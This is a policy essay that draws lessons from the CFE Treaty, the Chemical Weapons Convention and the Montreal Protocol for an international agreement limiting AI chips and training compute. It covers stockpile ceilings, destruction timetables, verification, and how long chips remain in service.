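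The practice didn't break the treaty, and it probably made NATO's reductions easier to accept. By then NATO held 57,194 items, far below the 78,800 it was permitted. But its military strength fell by less than its number of weapons did.

The same exchange would be worse with chips. An ally that scrapped 10,000 older chips and received 10,000 B300s would have as many chips as before but about ten times the capacity. If the agreement counted H100-equivalents, the ally would have to scrap about 102,000 older chips to make room for the B300s. Transfers would then do little to undermine the limit on total capacity, and they could help by moving capacity into data centers that inspectors already monitor.

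### Higher limits for Russia, and the end of the treaty

The treaty also limited equipment in particular regions, so that neither side could mass its forces near a border. In its northern and southern border regions, known as the flanks, Russia could have only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units, plus 600 tanks and 800 armoured vehicles in storage. Russia had accepted these numbers after the Soviet collapse, but its generals resented them. The war in Chechnya, which lies in the southern flank, made Russia even less willing to comply.

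When the flank limits took effect in November 1995, Russia was above them. The other parties responded in May 1996 by shrinking the flank zone and allowing Russia 1,897 tanks and 4,397 armoured vehicles in what remained, falling to 1,800 and 3,700 in 1999. Wallner notes that the first two figures were roughly what Russia already had there. In return, Russia agreed to accept ten more inspections a year and to report its holdings in the zone every six months.

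The compromise kept the rest of the treaty working and left the overall ceilings unchanged, but it raised the limit that one country had exceeded to fit that country. A party to an AI agreement that is 300,000 chips over its ceiling on the last day might expect the same treatment, especially if the other parties badly want it to stay in the agreement. They could make exceeding the ceiling less attractive by granting extra time instead of a higher ceiling, and by keeping the excess chips switched off in the meantime.

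In 1999 the parties signed an updated treaty for a Europe without the Warsaw Pact. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Moldova and Georgia, which Russia never did. Russia stopped applying the original treaty on December 12, 2007, and the UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2016) notes that data on Russian holdings had been unavailable since then. Russia formally withdrew on November 7, 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine, and NATO's members responded by suspending their participation.

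The tanks that the parties cut up in the 1990s stayed destroyed, but the treaty never limited production, so a country that left could build new ones. Chips would be easier to replace. At the 2026 pace of building in Johor and Batam alone, a party that left an AI agreement would need less than a year to replace the 800,000 H100-equivalents it had scrapped, if the factories were still running and their owners were willing to sell.

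## The Chemical Weapons Convention: destroying a stockpile on a timetable

The CFE Treaty left each side with tens of thousands of weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union once planned a similar limit for chemical weapons. On June 1, 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an accord that would have cut each country's stock to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002. Both countries would have stopped production when the accord took effect and started destroying weapons before 1993, with inspections to confirm it.

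The accord also committed them to support a worldwide ban, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created one. Its members must destroy all their chemical weapons. Two stocks of 5,000 tons would have been about a seventh of the 72,304 tonnes that countries eventually declared and destroyed.

A ban is also easier to enforce than a ceiling. If inspectors found 50 tons of nerve agent in an unmarked warehouse, the Convention would require the country that owned it to destroy all of it, whatever else it had. Under the accord, the country might have blamed a bookkeeping error and pointed out that its total was still below 5,000 tons. A ban also removes any excuse for keeping a factory to replace aging weapons. The MIRI draft similarly bans large clusters of chips outside declared facilities, so a single one is a violation no matter how many chips the country has in total.

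### Locking up the weapons before destroying them

The Convention took effect in April 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. The treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, gave each country 30 days after joining to declare its weapons, including the weight of each chemical and the coordinates of every storage site. Each country also had to report large transfers since 1946, so inspectors could compare a seller's account with the buyer's.

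By the time a country submitted its declaration, it had to stop moving weapons out of storage, except to destroy them. Inspectors then checked the stock, used seals and tags to detect any removal, and could install monitoring equipment. They gave 48 hours' notice of later visits and chose the sites so that their timing was unpredictable. The country could maintain the weapons but couldn't replace the chemicals or modify the munitions. Countries had to stop production immediately and close their weapons factories within 90 days, which meant disconnecting the equipment and cutting road and rail links for heavy transport.

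Destruction took much longer. The Convention sets a four-step timetable for Category 1, which covers weapons made with chemicals on a list called Schedule 1, the most toxic agents and their key ingredients. The last column of the table applies the same timetable to a stock of AI chips that stay in use. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that owners replace chips that wear out.

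| Deadline | Category 1 weapons destroyed, at least | Training value of the remaining chips (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 (3 years) | 1% | 27 |
| April 2002 (5 years) | 20% | 194 |
| April 2004 (7 years) | 45% | 1,200 |
| April 2007 (10 years) | 100% | 0 |

Countries had only five years to destroy their other chemical weapons and empty munitions, in equal yearly amounts. The most dangerous weapons had the longest deadline because destroying them safely required special plants. Destroying the first 1% mainly showed that a country had a working plant. The schedule left more than half of the stock for the last three years.

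This slow start was tolerable because the weapons were already in inspected storage, where they didn't become more powerful. Chips that stay in use, however, would become far more useful long before the final deadline. An AI agreement could copy the Convention's order, but the chips meant for destruction would have to be switched off at the start and destroyed within months rather than years. The closest rule in the MIRI draft requires owners to power off chips whose work inspectors can't check.

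The deadlines were percentages of each country's stockpile, so countries with larger stockpiles had to destroy more. Suppose one country has 40,000 tonnes and another has 10,000. After each destroys 45%, they have 22,000 and 5,500. The first still has four times as much, but the gap has shrunk from 30,000 tonnes to 16,500, and it disappears when both reach zero. The treaty bases its timetable on this principle of "levelling out". The Washington naval ratio had no end point at which the gap would close, which is one reason Japanese officers resented it.

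### Eleven years late

A country that couldn't finish by April 2007 could ask for more time, but it had to apply at least a year before the deadline and submit a detailed plan. The members could attach conditions to the extension, and the country had to report on its progress every 90 days. The treaty didn't allow any extension beyond April 2012.

The United States missed even that date. It destroyed its last chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on July 7, 2023, at the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky. The United States was the last country with a declared stock, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. The country finished more than 11 years after the treaty's deadline, though 12 weeks before September 30, 2023, the date it had committed to, according to Israel National News.

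VOA, the US government's broadcaster, described destroying the US stockpile as a complicated technological challenge that had taken more than 30 years. The United States must therefore have started before the Convention took effect, and it needed another 26 years after that to finish.

Some of the difficulty came from the treaty's safety rules. Countries could not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. They had to use specially designed plants, meet national standards for safety and emissions, and give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment. Before a plant could start, the OPCW had to visit it, prepare an inspection plan and install its equipment. If safety and speed conflicted, countries were more likely to delay destruction than compromise safety.

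Each country also had to pay for destroying its own weapons and, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decided otherwise, for the inspections. The countries with the most weapons therefore had the largest bills. This is fair in one sense, since they chose to build the weapons, but it gives a government short of money a reason to go slowly, as Belarus did with its tanks.

The treaty survived the missed deadline. The United States remained a member and kept destroying its weapons, and the OPCW had 193 member states when it finished. The other members could probably tolerate the delay because they knew where the remaining weapons were and inspectors were watching them. The United States couldn't add to the stockpile or improve it, and the stockpile was shrinking. If the other members had made membership too unpleasant, the United States might have left and ended inspectors' access to the sites.

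A delay in destroying AI chips could be equally harmless if the chips stayed off. But an owner who could keep using them until they were destroyed would benefit from every month of delay. Penalties should therefore be much heavier for switching a chip back on than for destroying it late.

The Convention's ten-year deadline ran from April 1997 even for countries that joined later, so a country that joined in 2005 had only two years left to destroy its weapons. A country that joins after 2007 must destroy them as soon as possible, on a timetable set by the Executive Council. Governments therefore couldn't get a fresh ten years by joining late. An AI agreement should have the same rule, particularly if late joiners could otherwise keep training large models while everyone else was cutting back.

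### What countries could keep or leave in place

The treaty required countries to destroy their weapons factories within the same ten years, but it allowed them to convert some to civilian use. To convert a factory, a country had to show a compelling need and get the other members' approval. It then had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features of the buildings that an ordinary chemical plant wouldn't have. The converted plant could not handle chemicals on Schedule 1 or on the next list, Schedule 2, and inspectors could enter it at any time for ten years after the conversion.

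The original deadline for conversion was April 2003. A later amendment gave countries that joined after that date up to six years from joining, which is more generous than the rule for weapons. The difference makes some sense, because a closed factory without its special equipment is less of a threat than a finished weapon.

Under the treaty, a converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian plant. This test would not work for a data center full of AI chips. Any civilian data center with the same chips can train a model, so a converted one could pass without any changes. The owner would have to remove the AI chips, or at least the fast connections between them. The building, cooling and power supply are worth a lot of money, and the owner could still use them for ordinary computing.

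Each country may also keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for research, medicine or protection, for example to test gas masks. If all 193 members held the maximum, the total would be less than 0.3% of what countries destroyed. Most production must take place at a single small site in each country, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare anything.

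Old and abandoned weapons have separate rules. A country may leave weapons in the ground if it buried them before 1977, and it doesn't have to recover weapons it dumped at sea before 1985. It can treat weapons made before 1925 as toxic waste. A country that abandoned weapons on another country's territory must pay for destroying them and provide the experts and equipment, and the host country must cooperate. When the last declared stockpile had been destroyed, OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias said that old and abandoned weapons still needed to be recovered and destroyed.

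The convention exempts dumped weapons because some are too difficult to recover. An AI agreement would need a similar exemption for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, although these would still work as well as ever, unlike a shell on the seabed, which is hard for anyone to use. The rule on abandoned weapons is a useful precedent for AI chips left in another country. If a company had to scrap chips it owned in a foreign data center, its government could be responsible for covering the cost, and the host government for giving inspectors access.

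### Undeclared stocks

The OPCW's total covers only the weapons that countries declared. Some states are believed to have secret reserves, according to SpaceWar's report on the last American rocket. Inspecting storage sites doesn't solve this problem, because inspectors go to the sites that the country has declared.

Syria was a member of the Convention, and so had a duty to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, when the OPCW's Executive Council passed a decision in 2020 on its possession and use of them. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that 29 members voted in favour and three against, with nine abstentions. It was the first decision in the treaty's 23 years to begin a process by which members could hold another member responsible for a major breach.

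So membership and inspections did not ensure that a country had given up its weapons. The OPCW has had to create new bodies to check declarations and investigate attacks. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) suggests making them part of the OPCW's regular work. An AI agreement should probably have such bodies from the beginning, because checking declared data centers is a different job from looking for undeclared ones.

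How much a hidden stock matters depends on what its owner wants to do. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, while an assassin needs very little, and the Convention's inspections are much better suited to finding large stockpiles. AI has a similar divide between running a hidden model on a large scale and misusing a single copy.

### New nerve agents on the strictest list

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The British government said the poison was a novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Novichoks were not on Schedule 1. Kelle recounts that the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered them in 2011 but had no reliable information about what they were.

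The members responded by changing Schedule 1 for the first time since the treaty took effect. This change is the closest the Convention has come to lowering a limit, because it applied the strictest rules to chemicals that laboratories could previously hold under looser ones.

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed adding chemicals to Schedule 1 of the convention. Russia made its own proposal the following month. The Executive Council approved the first proposal and rejected Russia's, partly because one of its five elements didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the approval and Burundi objected to the rejection, so both proposals went to a conference of all members. After Russia modified its proposal, the conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019. The additions were novichoks and another group of nerve agents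 called carbamates, according to Costanzi Research's *cwc schedule 1 amendment*.

Russia could delay the change but couldn't veto it. If the conference had failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority would have been enough, and the change would have applied to every member. The MIRI draft is weaker on this point because either the United States or China could block a lower cap.

The Convention's procedure would be too slow for AI, though. The new list took effect on June 7, 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same amount of computation would accomplish about 12 times as much by the end of such a delay. The MIRI draft deals with this better by letting its Director-General lower a threshold immediately, subject to a later vote.

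### What existing holders had to do

The treaty has no explicit rules for declaring facilities that already work with a chemical when members add it to the list, so the OPCW's staff had to use the existing rules to work out a transition. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) distinguishes four situations.

| Situation on June 7, 2020 | What the country had to do |
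|---|---|
| Declared facility already working with the new chemicals | Report any changes to the facility by October 2, 2020; work could continue |
| Undeclared facility already working with them | Declare the facility by October 2, 2020, if the work would continue in 2021; accept an inspection as soon as possible |
| Declared facility planning to start | Give 180 days' notice of any changes to the facility |
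| New facility planning to start | Declare it 180 days before work begins |

By March 31, 2021, countries also had to declare what these facilities had done with the chemicals, but only since June 7, 2020. Transfers between countries came under the stricter rules immediately.

The treaty normally requires 180 days' notice before a facility changes. Applied literally, this rule could have forced laboratories to stop work for six months even though the changes had already happened. The OPCW staff decided that a report by October 2 would be enough. This gave existing users 117 days from the start of the new rules, or almost ten months from the official notice of the change in December 2019. New users had to wait, which is reasonable because they had no ongoing work to interrupt.

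This would be a good model for the small company in the MIRI draft whose 12 chips suddenly exceed a limit of eight. The company could report the chips within a few months and continue ordinary work in the meantime, but large training runs would have to stop at once.

The guidance covers only declarations and inspections. The treaty itself sets the limits on quantity and purpose, and it provides no extra time to meet them. A country with 950 kilograms of chemicals already on Schedule 1 and 100 kilograms of the new ones would apparently have had to dispose of 50 kilograms by June 7, 2020, to stay within its one-tonne limit. The new chemicals also could no longer be used for ordinary industrial purposes. In practice this may have affected hardly anyone. Kelle says it is unclear how many countries had to change anything, although some evidently did.

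But holding the chemicals as weapons had been illegal all along. The Convention counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and has a type and quantity that fit that use. The schedules only list which chemicals need special controls. A country that had novichok weapons in 1997 should have declared them within 30 days and, since they weren't yet on Schedule 1, destroyed them by April 2002. The 2019 decision gave such a country no new grace period.

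### A general ban with a list for inspectors

The new list was soon out of date. In August 2020, two months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to Kelle, OPCW tests of his samples found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but wasn't on any schedule. The poisoning still counted as a use of chemical weapons under the general definition. Kelle concludes that lists can't fully implement a general ban, and recommends that members reaffirm and clarify the definition.

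A FLOP cap has the same weakness as a list of chemicals, because a developer can build a dangerous model that stays just under it. An AI agreement could follow the Convention by banning dangerous systems in general terms and using the cap mainly to decide which training runs need approval and inspection. The parties would still lower the cap as algorithms improved. But if evaluators found that an old model gave real help with biological weapons, the model would be illegal regardless of its training compute. This would close the gap that the MIRI draft leaves for models trained lawfully under the treaty.

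Deciding which AI models count as dangerous would be difficult. Chemists can measure how toxic a substance is, and few people have a legitimate reason to own a tonne of nerve agent. But a capable model has many legitimate uses, and competent evaluators might disagree about whether it helps with a weapon much more than a search engine does. Governments would also be tempted to judge their rivals' models dangerous and their own acceptable. The parties would need to agree on tests in advance and have someone independent run them. They would probably still argue about the results, but that seems better than having no way to act when a model fails.

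### Chips and models compared with nerve agents

Inspectors could follow the destruction of chemical weapons closely because the weapons were physical objects. They checked the weapons in storage, tagged some for sampling, received notice of each shipment and watched the destruction. Inspectors could do all of this with chips, and more easily. Shredding chips doesn't risk poisoning anyone, so an owner wouldn't need to spend years designing a plant. A site that could shred 1,000 eight-chip servers a day would destroy 800,000 chips in 100 days.

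The economics are much less favourable for AI chips than for chemical weapons. VOA called the American chemical stockpile obsolete. Locking it up cost the government no income, and destroying it eventually ended the expense of guarding it. A stock of 800,000 H100s is worth about $25 billion. If the chips last five years, an owner who keeps them switched off loses about $14 million a day in depreciation, plus the revenue they could have earned. Owners would lobby for exemptions, and some would hide chips.

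That is a good reason to store and destroy only the chips that the parties want to remove, and to let the rest run under inspection. It is also a reason to destroy the removed chips quickly, so that their owners have less time to campaign for their return. After five years in storage, most would be nearly worthless anyway.

A destruction timetable makes little sense for models. They are commercially valuable, as chips are, but inspectors can't weigh them or be sure that they have seen every copy destroyed. Destroying part of a stock of nerve agent reduces it, but a model's owner can replace deleted copies from any copy that remains.

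The Convention's allowance for research is a more useful precedent. Evaluators might need a dangerous model to develop defences against it, just as laboratories need nerve agents to test protective equipment. A limit on quantity, like the Convention's one tonne, would achieve nothing because the evaluators could copy the model. But the parties could adapt the rule about a single small production site by allowing each country one approved facility where evaluators could run the model, with inspectors present and no outside network connection.

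## The Montreal Protocol: ending production and letting existing stock run down

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut, and later to end, the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the protocol let people keep the chemicals already in use. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and halons, used to put out fires. When these gases escape, they slowly rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

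The parties tightened the limits repeatedly. The limits applied to each country's new supply in a year, not to equipment people already owned, so tightening them never put an existing refrigerator in violation.

### What the treaty counts

The treaty defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Under *Article 3* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme, a country calculates its consumption by adding production and imports and subtracting exports. It first multiplies the amount of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a value of 1 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 20 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 30 therefore has a consumption of 100 + 40 + 20 − 30 = 130. Chips of different speeds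 can be added together in a similar way by converting them to H100-equivalents.

Running an old refrigerator for twenty years does not count as consumption in this sense. The original definitions in UNEP's *Article 1* excluded chemicals inside manufactured products. The current version also excludes recycled chemicals from production, so a mechanic can refill an air conditioner with CFC-12 from a scrapped one, even though the limit on new production is zero.

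When countries calculate their production, they also subtract the amount they destroy. Read literally, this rule lets a country with a limit of zero make ten tonnes of a chemical if it destroys ten tonnes of old stock. An AI agreement with the same rule would let owners replace worn-out chips with new ones indefinitely.

### How the parties brought the dates forward

The 1987 agreement would have only halved CFC consumption in richer countries, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*, a history by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The parties replaced its timetable in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The later figures in the table come from UNEP's *Annex I* for London and *Annex I* for Copenhagen. All percentages are shares of a country's 1986 level.

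| Agreed in | CFC limit in richer countries | Halon limit in richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 100% from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 100% from 1992, 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 | Zero from 1994 |

The London timetable would have let a country consume a total of 245% of its 1986 level of CFCs between 1994 and the end of 1999. Copenhagen cut that total to 50% of the 1986 level, which left much less new material to stockpile or put into equipment.

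The parties could move this quickly because changes to the limits for chemicals already in the treaty, called adjustments, didn't need ratification. If the parties couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority was enough, as long as it represented at least half of total consumption. Under the current rule in UNEP's text, the consumption condition has been replaced by a requirement for a majority among developing countries and another among the rest. An adjustment binds every party, normally six months after official notice. According to the United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, the Copenhagen adjustments took effect on September 22, 1993, just over three months before the halon limit fell to zero.

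Only producers and importers had to stop at three months' notice. Owners of fire extinguishers did not have to hand them in, for which three months would have been very short notice. Limits on new chips could be lowered just as fast without putting any existing owner in breach, whereas lowering the MIRI draft's limit on undeclared clusters could put existing owners in breach.

### How much remained in old equipment

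Researchers call the chemicals left in old equipment "banks". They can estimate a bank by taking all the CFC ever produced and subtracting what has escaped, which they infer from measurements of the air. They can also start from sales of each product and estimate how fast it leaks.

The first method is very sensitive to errors. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* (Lickley, Solomon and colleagues, 2020) showed this for CFC-11. If companies had produced 5% more than they reported, the estimated bank in 2011 would be about 50% larger. The estimate also depends on how long the gas is assumed to last in the atmosphere. With a lifetime of 45 years, the estimated bank was empty by 2010, but with newer lifetime estimates, which average about 63 years, it still held around a million tonnes.

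Lickley and colleagues combined the two methods. Their model updates the bank each year:

B(t) = (1 − d) × P(t) + (1 − r) × B(t − 1)

where B is the bank, P is production, d is the share of new production that escapes almost immediately, and r is the share of the old bank that leaks in a year. They began with published ranges for production and leakage, then used the air measurements to narrow them. By this estimate, companies had probably produced 13% more CFC-11 since 1955 than earlier assessments assumed, and the banks of CFC-11 and CFC-12 were larger than those assessments had found.

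If the banks are left to leak, chlorine over Antarctica will return to its 1980 level in 2080. Destroying them all in 2020 would have brought that forward to 2074, and destroying them in 2000 to 2067. The leaks also warm the climate. Lickley and colleagues estimate that the banks released the equivalent of 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2020, and will release another 9 billion by 2100. Destroying the banks in 2020 would therefore have prevented just over a quarter of the warming emissions that destroying them in 2000 would have prevented.

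Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022) later extended the estimates to other chemicals in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*. They found that halons, CFC-11 and CFC-12 make up most of the banks when weighted by their damage to ozone.

The exemption for feedstock, which factories turn into other chemicals, may prove at least as harmful. The treaty doesn't count feedstock because the parties expected almost none of it to escape. Reimann et al. (2026) project that feedstock-related emissions will be 3.6% of production, not the 0.5% assumed earlier. According to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. The American export exemption for chips that run recommender systems carries a similar risk.

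Uncertainty about the size of the banks also makes cheating harder to detect. CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012 by more than Lickley and colleagues could attribute to old equipment, which supports other evidence that someone was still making the chemical. But *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* points out that poor estimates of the banks limit attempts to work out how much was being made.

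The same arithmetic applies to chips. If factories have reported making 10 million and owners have scrapped 9 million, 1 million should remain. If the factories actually made 5% more, 1.5 million remain. Because of such errors, inspectors who find an unfamiliar cluster can't easily tell whether its chips are old ones that nobody counted or new ones from a secret production line. Serial numbers would help, but only if the register is complete before production stops.

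### Whether someone should have collected the banks

The case for collecting them is strongest for discarded refrigerators and air conditioners, because a technician can pump out the refrigerant without anyone losing a working appliance. The parties could have required this from the beginning, and judging by the figures for 2000, the benefit would probably have been large.

Foam is harder to deal with because it is inside walls and roofs, where it also saves energy. Removing it from a building still in use could do more harm than good. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), which advises the parties, describes a new model in which most of the HCFC-141b (a later foam chemical) remaining in 2040 is in buildings. Extracting it before demolition is likely to cost more than recovering gas from refrigerators. Lickley and colleagues call it unrealistic to destroy every bank, but they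 think carefully burying old foam instead of shredding it would prevent some emissions.

The history of halon 1301 is a good argument for not destroying all existing stock. Aircraft still depend on it to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Richer countries stopped producing it in 1994 and the rest by 2010, so airlines rely on recycled halon. If governments had destroyed the existing halon in the 1990s, they would probably have had to allow new production for aircraft or ground the planes.

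That supply is now running out. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel estimates that about 31,000 tonnes remain, roughly half of it in Japan, but most is inside fire systems whose owners intend to keep them. Owners refill leaking systems from the stock still for sale, which fell from 15,500 tonnes in the 2015 analysis to 7,620 in the 2022 one. The panel expects the stock for sale to run out between 2031 and 2039. Its earlier forecasts extended as late as 2056, and each revision has moved the range earlier.

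The parties have noted with concern that some owners are destroying halon to earn carbon credits. This helps the climate but leaves less halon for airlines, which still need it. It suggests that a government should find out who will still need an old stock before paying people to destroy it.

### Exemptions and payments

The treaty lets the parties permit new production for uses they agree are essential, as they did with CFCs for asthma inhalers. In 2025 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization encouraged governments to work with the Protocol's advisers on managing the halon banks, including a possible essential-use request for aircraft cargo holds. The parties could therefore eventually allow halon production again, more than thirty years after richer countries stopped it.

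The Protocol also made an exception for existing equipment when it phased out HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs. Richer countries were to end consumption by 2020, except for a small allowance until 2030 for servicing existing equipment, according to SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*. Without such an allowance, owners may have to scrap working machines because they can't refill them.

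Poorer countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, 14 years longer than richer ones. Until then, producers could keep making limited amounts for poorer countries. UNEP's *Article 2A* reduced that production to 80% of its late-1990s average in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010. Richer countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which has helped factories in poorer countries switch to other chemicals.

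Both measures addressed the reasonable complaint that a ban on new CFCs hurts a country where few people own a refrigerator more than one where nearly everyone does. A ban on new chips would likewise hurt countries with few data centers more than those with many. Giving them extra years of chip production would defeat the purpose of the ban, since the extra chips could train large models. Wealthier countries could instead pay for them to have remote access to computing in inspected facilities.

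### How long AI chips stay in service

Company accounts give one estimate of a chip's life. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing so quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two to three years would be more realistic. All these figures describe how long a chip is worth running while better chips keep coming onto the market.

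Chips can physically last longer than that. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and faulty chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. Many faults need only a restart or a repair, so permanent losses were probably lower. Even at 9% a year, about 62% of the chips would still work after five years.

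Owners therefore seem to replace most chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If an agreement ends production, that reason disappears, and owners will keep their chips until they break and will use parts from dead servers to repair others. The MIRI draft's estimate that a chip lasts only a few years may be too low if no new chips are made.

### Waiting for the chips to wear out

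If production stops and owners retire a fifth of the original stock each year, no chips are left after five years. The table shows how much training the remaining chips can do in that case, compared with the whole stock at the start. In the last column, owners instead keep every chip until it fails, and 9% of the remaining chips fail each year.

| Years | Chips left | Training value, algorithms improve 1.25-fold a year | Training value, 3-fold a year | Training value, 3-fold a year, 9% of chips fail |
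|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.9 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 10.8 | 20 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 | 16.2 | 56 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 152 |

With threefold progress a year, the 60% of chips that remain after two years can do 5.4 times as much effective training as the original stock. The danger keeps growing for about four years, then disappears when the last chips retire. The last column assumes that chips have no fixed lifespan and retire only when they fail, so the danger grows for much longer.

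A data center with 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. After four years, it would have only 20,000 of those chips left, but with algorithms 81 times as efficient, they could match that run in about 17 hours.

CFCs are different because a tonne of CFC-12 leaking from old air conditioners does no more damage in 2026 than it would have in 1996, so the remaining threat shrinks as the stock runs down.

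Waiting would be enough if retirement kept up with better algorithms. If a share r of the remaining chips retires each year and algorithms improve by a factor of g, the stock becomes no more useful for training as long as

g ≤ 1 / (1 − r).

If a fifth of the chips retire each year, the losses offset progress of up to 25% a year. If 9% fail each year, they offset only 10%. To offset threefold progress, two-thirds of the chips would have to retire every year. Most published estimates of progress are far above 25% a year, so natural wear would be enough only if restrictions on AI research worked extremely well.

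Ending production still helps. If owners could replace every chip that wore out, as the MIRI draft's production limits might allow, the stock would become nine times as useful for training after two years instead of 5.4 times. A ban also prevents a country from quickly rebuilding its stock. But inspectors would have to monitor the old chips throughout, or owners would have to switch them off.

The parties could also give each chip an expiry date. If the register records when a chip was made, they could require its owner to hand it in five years later, whether or not it still works. This would stop owners from keeping chips in use for longer by repairing them, but it would also mean scrapping some usable chips.

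### What scarcity does to old chips and models

Halon 1301 has become valuable enough to change how people treat old equipment. An earlier estimate was that shipbreakers could recover 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but recent figures from Bangladesh and India total 22 tonnes over three years. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has confirmed that many ships no longer have their halon cylinders when they reach the breaking yards. Shipowners keep the cylinders as spares for other ships and thieves steal them during long stops, though some ports also require owners to remove them.

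Chips could become more valuable in the same way. If customers spend the same total amount on computing after two years, the surviving 60% of chips will each earn two-thirds more than before. After four years, each will earn five times as much. Demand could fall, especially if better algorithms let customers do the same work on fewer chips. But if chips do become more valuable, owners will have good reason to repair old ones, and thieves will have good reason to steal them. A government that intends to buy out chips should therefore do so early or fix the price in advance.

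Scarcity could also help with enforcement. Someone who owns lawful chips loses money when a competitor smuggles in new ones, so owners might report violations that inspectors would miss.

Models don't wear out, so they fall out of use only when better or cheaper ones replace them. Cheaper models could still displace many old ones under a cap, and a chip shortage would strengthen the incentive to switch. A new model that is just as capable but needs half as many chips would attract most of the old model's users.

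But that requires a new model that is just as capable. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and an exempted model was trained with 10^26. If the cap stays fixed and algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could legally match the old model after about 4.2 years. If the parties lower the cap in line with algorithmic progress, developers can never legally match it. The old model would then stay in use for the same reason halon does in aircraft, because there is no approved substitute.

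The owner of an existing model above the lowered cap could charge more for access every year that demand grows, and anyone who stole the weights would have a model that no developer could lawfully make. A falling cap thus protects the strongest old models from newer ones that would otherwise replace them. If negotiators want those old models out of service, they will have to set a date for retiring them.
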